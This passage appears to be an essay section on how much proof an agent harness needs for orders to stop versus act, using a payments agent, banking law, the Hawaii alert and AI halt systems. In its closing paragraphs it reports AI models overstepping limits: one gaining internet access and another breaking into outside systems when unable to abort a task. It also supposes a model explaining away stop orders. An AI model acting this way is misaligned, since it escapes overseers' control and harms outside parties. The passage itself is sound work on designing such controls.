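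Requiring less proof for orders to stop than for orders to act would remove some of the tension between these risks. The idea is attractive because a false order to stop a payment seems to cost little, while a false order to make one could cost the whole amount.

Let p be the chance that an order is right, W the loss from obeying it if it is wrong, and R the loss from ignoring it if it is right. A receiver who can only obey or ignore the order should obey when

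pR > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + R).

For the $48,000 invoice, a day's delay costs about $16 in late charges. The pump in the last row is an invented example.

| Order | Loss if it is wrong and the receiver obeys | Loss if it is right and the receiver ignores it | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the new account today | $48,000 | $16 | 99.97% |
| Hold that payment for a day | $16 | $48,000 | 0.03% |
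| Turn off a reactor's cooling pump | $2 million | $500,000 | 80% |

Even a very weak warning justifies delaying this payment by a day, while paying immediately requires near certainty. But the pump example shows that this difference comes from the consequences of each action, not from the word "stop." Shutting down a cooling pump, a ventilator or a payroll can do more damage than letting it run.

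An order to stop doing something can also mislead, because it may remove a safeguard. "Stop calling suppliers about new accounts" and "stop logging approvals" both do this, so they should need as much proof as an order to pay.

The formula also treats each order separately, but an attacker can send many. If an unsigned email can hold a payment for a day, someone who sends one every morning can block the payment indefinitely, and after a few months the supplier may stop delivering. A competitor or an angry former employee could do this without stealing anything. A weakly verified stop should therefore expire quickly. The harness could hold the payment for two hours while it asks the director, then return to its normal rules unless someone with authority extends the hold. It should ignore repeated stops that offer no new evidence.

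Banking law seems to contradict the proposal. Under Article 4A, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, a message canceling a payment has no effect unless it passes that procedure or the bank agrees to the cancellation. The drafters had good reason to require this, because a false cancellation could leave a seller unpaid after shipping the goods.

But the company can follow the banks in requiring full proof for a cancellation and still accept much weaker evidence for a short hold, because a hold only delays the payment. Restarting the payment should require as much proof as making it in the first place. Otherwise an impostor could undo a correct stop with a second email.

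### Halting an agent

A stop order also has to take effect quickly, which requires preparation. In Hawaii, officials received the false alert on their own phones three minutes after it went out, and they started to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). But the first official correction, on social media, came only after 13 minutes, and the confusion lasted 38 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced a review of its cancellation procedures the same day.

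According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has built a central system that can stop its models' output on a job within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The formula suggests that OpenAI's system should make it easy to halt one job and harder to halt everything. Wrongly stopping a single job for an hour wastes some computing time, so almost any engineer who sees something alarming should be able to stop one. A false order that stopped all training for eleven days would be very expensive, and someone might send one to sabotage the company. One person could still order a short halt of all training, if senior staff had to confirm it soon afterward.

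For the payments agent, 35 seconds could be too long, because software can send several payments in that time. A halt should block the payment tool before stopping the model. The harness should enforce the block so that it doesn't depend on the model's agreement. A model that can explain away evidence that its surroundings are real might also explain away an instruction to stop.

Stopping an agent doesn't remove its access. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe the same problem with nuclear weapons. A president who orders a limited strike may also release codes for further strikes, in case communications fail. If the president then decides to stop, the crews still have those codes. Replacing them often takes a full day at missile bases, and longer for submarines, some of which need days or weeks to return to port. A company that stops an agent should also cancel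 its access tokens, because another program with a copy could keep using them.

A halt can also leave work half done. If the agent has removed a supplier's old account from the register but hasn't yet entered the new one, nobody can pay that supplier. The harness should finish or reverse any change like this before it stops, but it should never finish a payment just because the agent had started preparing one.

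The payments agent should also always be able to end a task unfinished and report why. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. If the finance director approves a payment to a relative's firm, for example, the payments agent should hold the payment and send its question to someone the company has named in advance, such as the head of the audit committee, rather than to the director.
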